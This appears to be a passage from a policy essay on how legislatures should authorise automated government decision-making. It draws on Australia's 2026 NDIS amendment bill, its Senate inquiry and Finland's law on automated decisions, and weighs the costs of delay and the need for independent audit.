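The Australian government introduced the NDIS amendment bill on 14 May and allowed about two weeks for submissions. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026* (2026) called this period "wholly inadequate". The Senate inquiry was later extended, and held six days of hearings and received more than 4,000 submissions, according to WWDA's *NDIS Senate inquiry report DROs available for interview* (2026).

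Brennan and colleagues warned senators about automation in a submission devoted entirely to it, and People with Disability Australia's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) asked Parliament to prohibit automated decisions. The inquiry led to at least one change, which requires the agency head to publish each draft procedure seven days before making it. That leaves little time to test a rule that may affect thousands of people.

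Other evidence suggests that automation got limited attention. The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), a briefing for members, gave it less than one of its 19 pages. Much of the rest concerned who would lose access or funding, understandably the more urgent question for many people. People with Disability Australia's *PWDA slams Senate Committee's Recommendation to Pass NDIS Bill* (2026) reports that the committee made a single recommendation on 14 August, that the bill proceed.

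The Senate passed the bill on 18 August and the House of Representatives passed it on 19 August. Weisenberger counts 28 senators in favour, 12 against and 36 who did not vote, and criticises the absences. But Australian parties often pair absent senators from opposite sides so that their absences cancel out, which makes the number of absences poor evidence of how much senators cared.

Parliament's consent to automated claims processing is fairly convincing. Members voted on a specific text after an inquiry, and the memorandum gave the number of claims involved. Their consent to automating any decisions the minister adds later is much weaker, because the government said it had not yet done enough work to know whether or how to automate them. A vote is therefore not enough if members cannot yet know what they are approving.

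### What deliberate authorisation costs

The most obvious drawback is delay. In Finland, more than four years passed between the committee's first objections and the law taking effect. If a sound program would cut the wait for housing benefit by eight weeks for 96,000 families a year, holding it back for one year would make those families wait a combined 768,000 weeks longer. A legislature can limit this harm by allowing a short trial while it considers the permanent rules, provided that officials can still take the work back. It can also let agencies use existing powers for software that only does the same work faster.

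Strict rules can also prevent useful automation. Finland's ban on learned rules might well exclude a model like the one that protected vulnerable debtors in New South Wales. Brennan and colleagues suggest a sensible exception that lets software exercise discretion where this clearly benefits the person. However, a mistaken overpayment can later become a debt. They cite an audit of the system that calculates Australian pensions, which estimated A$3.67 billion in overpayments over three years, and A$1.33 billion in underpayments. The exception would work better if the agency could not reclaim money it had paid through its own error.

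Legislators can decide how many honest claimants a fraud program may wrongly suspect without reading its code, but they need someone independent to tell them what the program does and how often it fails. Most legislators know little about software, and in 1995 the US Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on such subjects. Audit offices can provide much of this information, and AI can help them compare code with the statute. If they use the same model that wrote the code, though, they might miss its mistakes.

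The hardest problem is a statute so broad that it authorises any automated system. Section 6A of Australia's social security law, in force throughout Robodebt, came close. A useful test is whether anyone can name a system the agency might want but the statute forbids. Finland's law passes because it forbids a machine-learning model from deciding claims alone.

Governments reply that narrow statutes soon go out of date and that returning to parliament for every change is impractical. This is a good reason to let a minister extend the list, but not to make the permission indefinite. Australia's parliament could have let the minister add a section to the NDIS list for two years, after which the permission would lapse unless both chambers had seen the results and voted to keep it.
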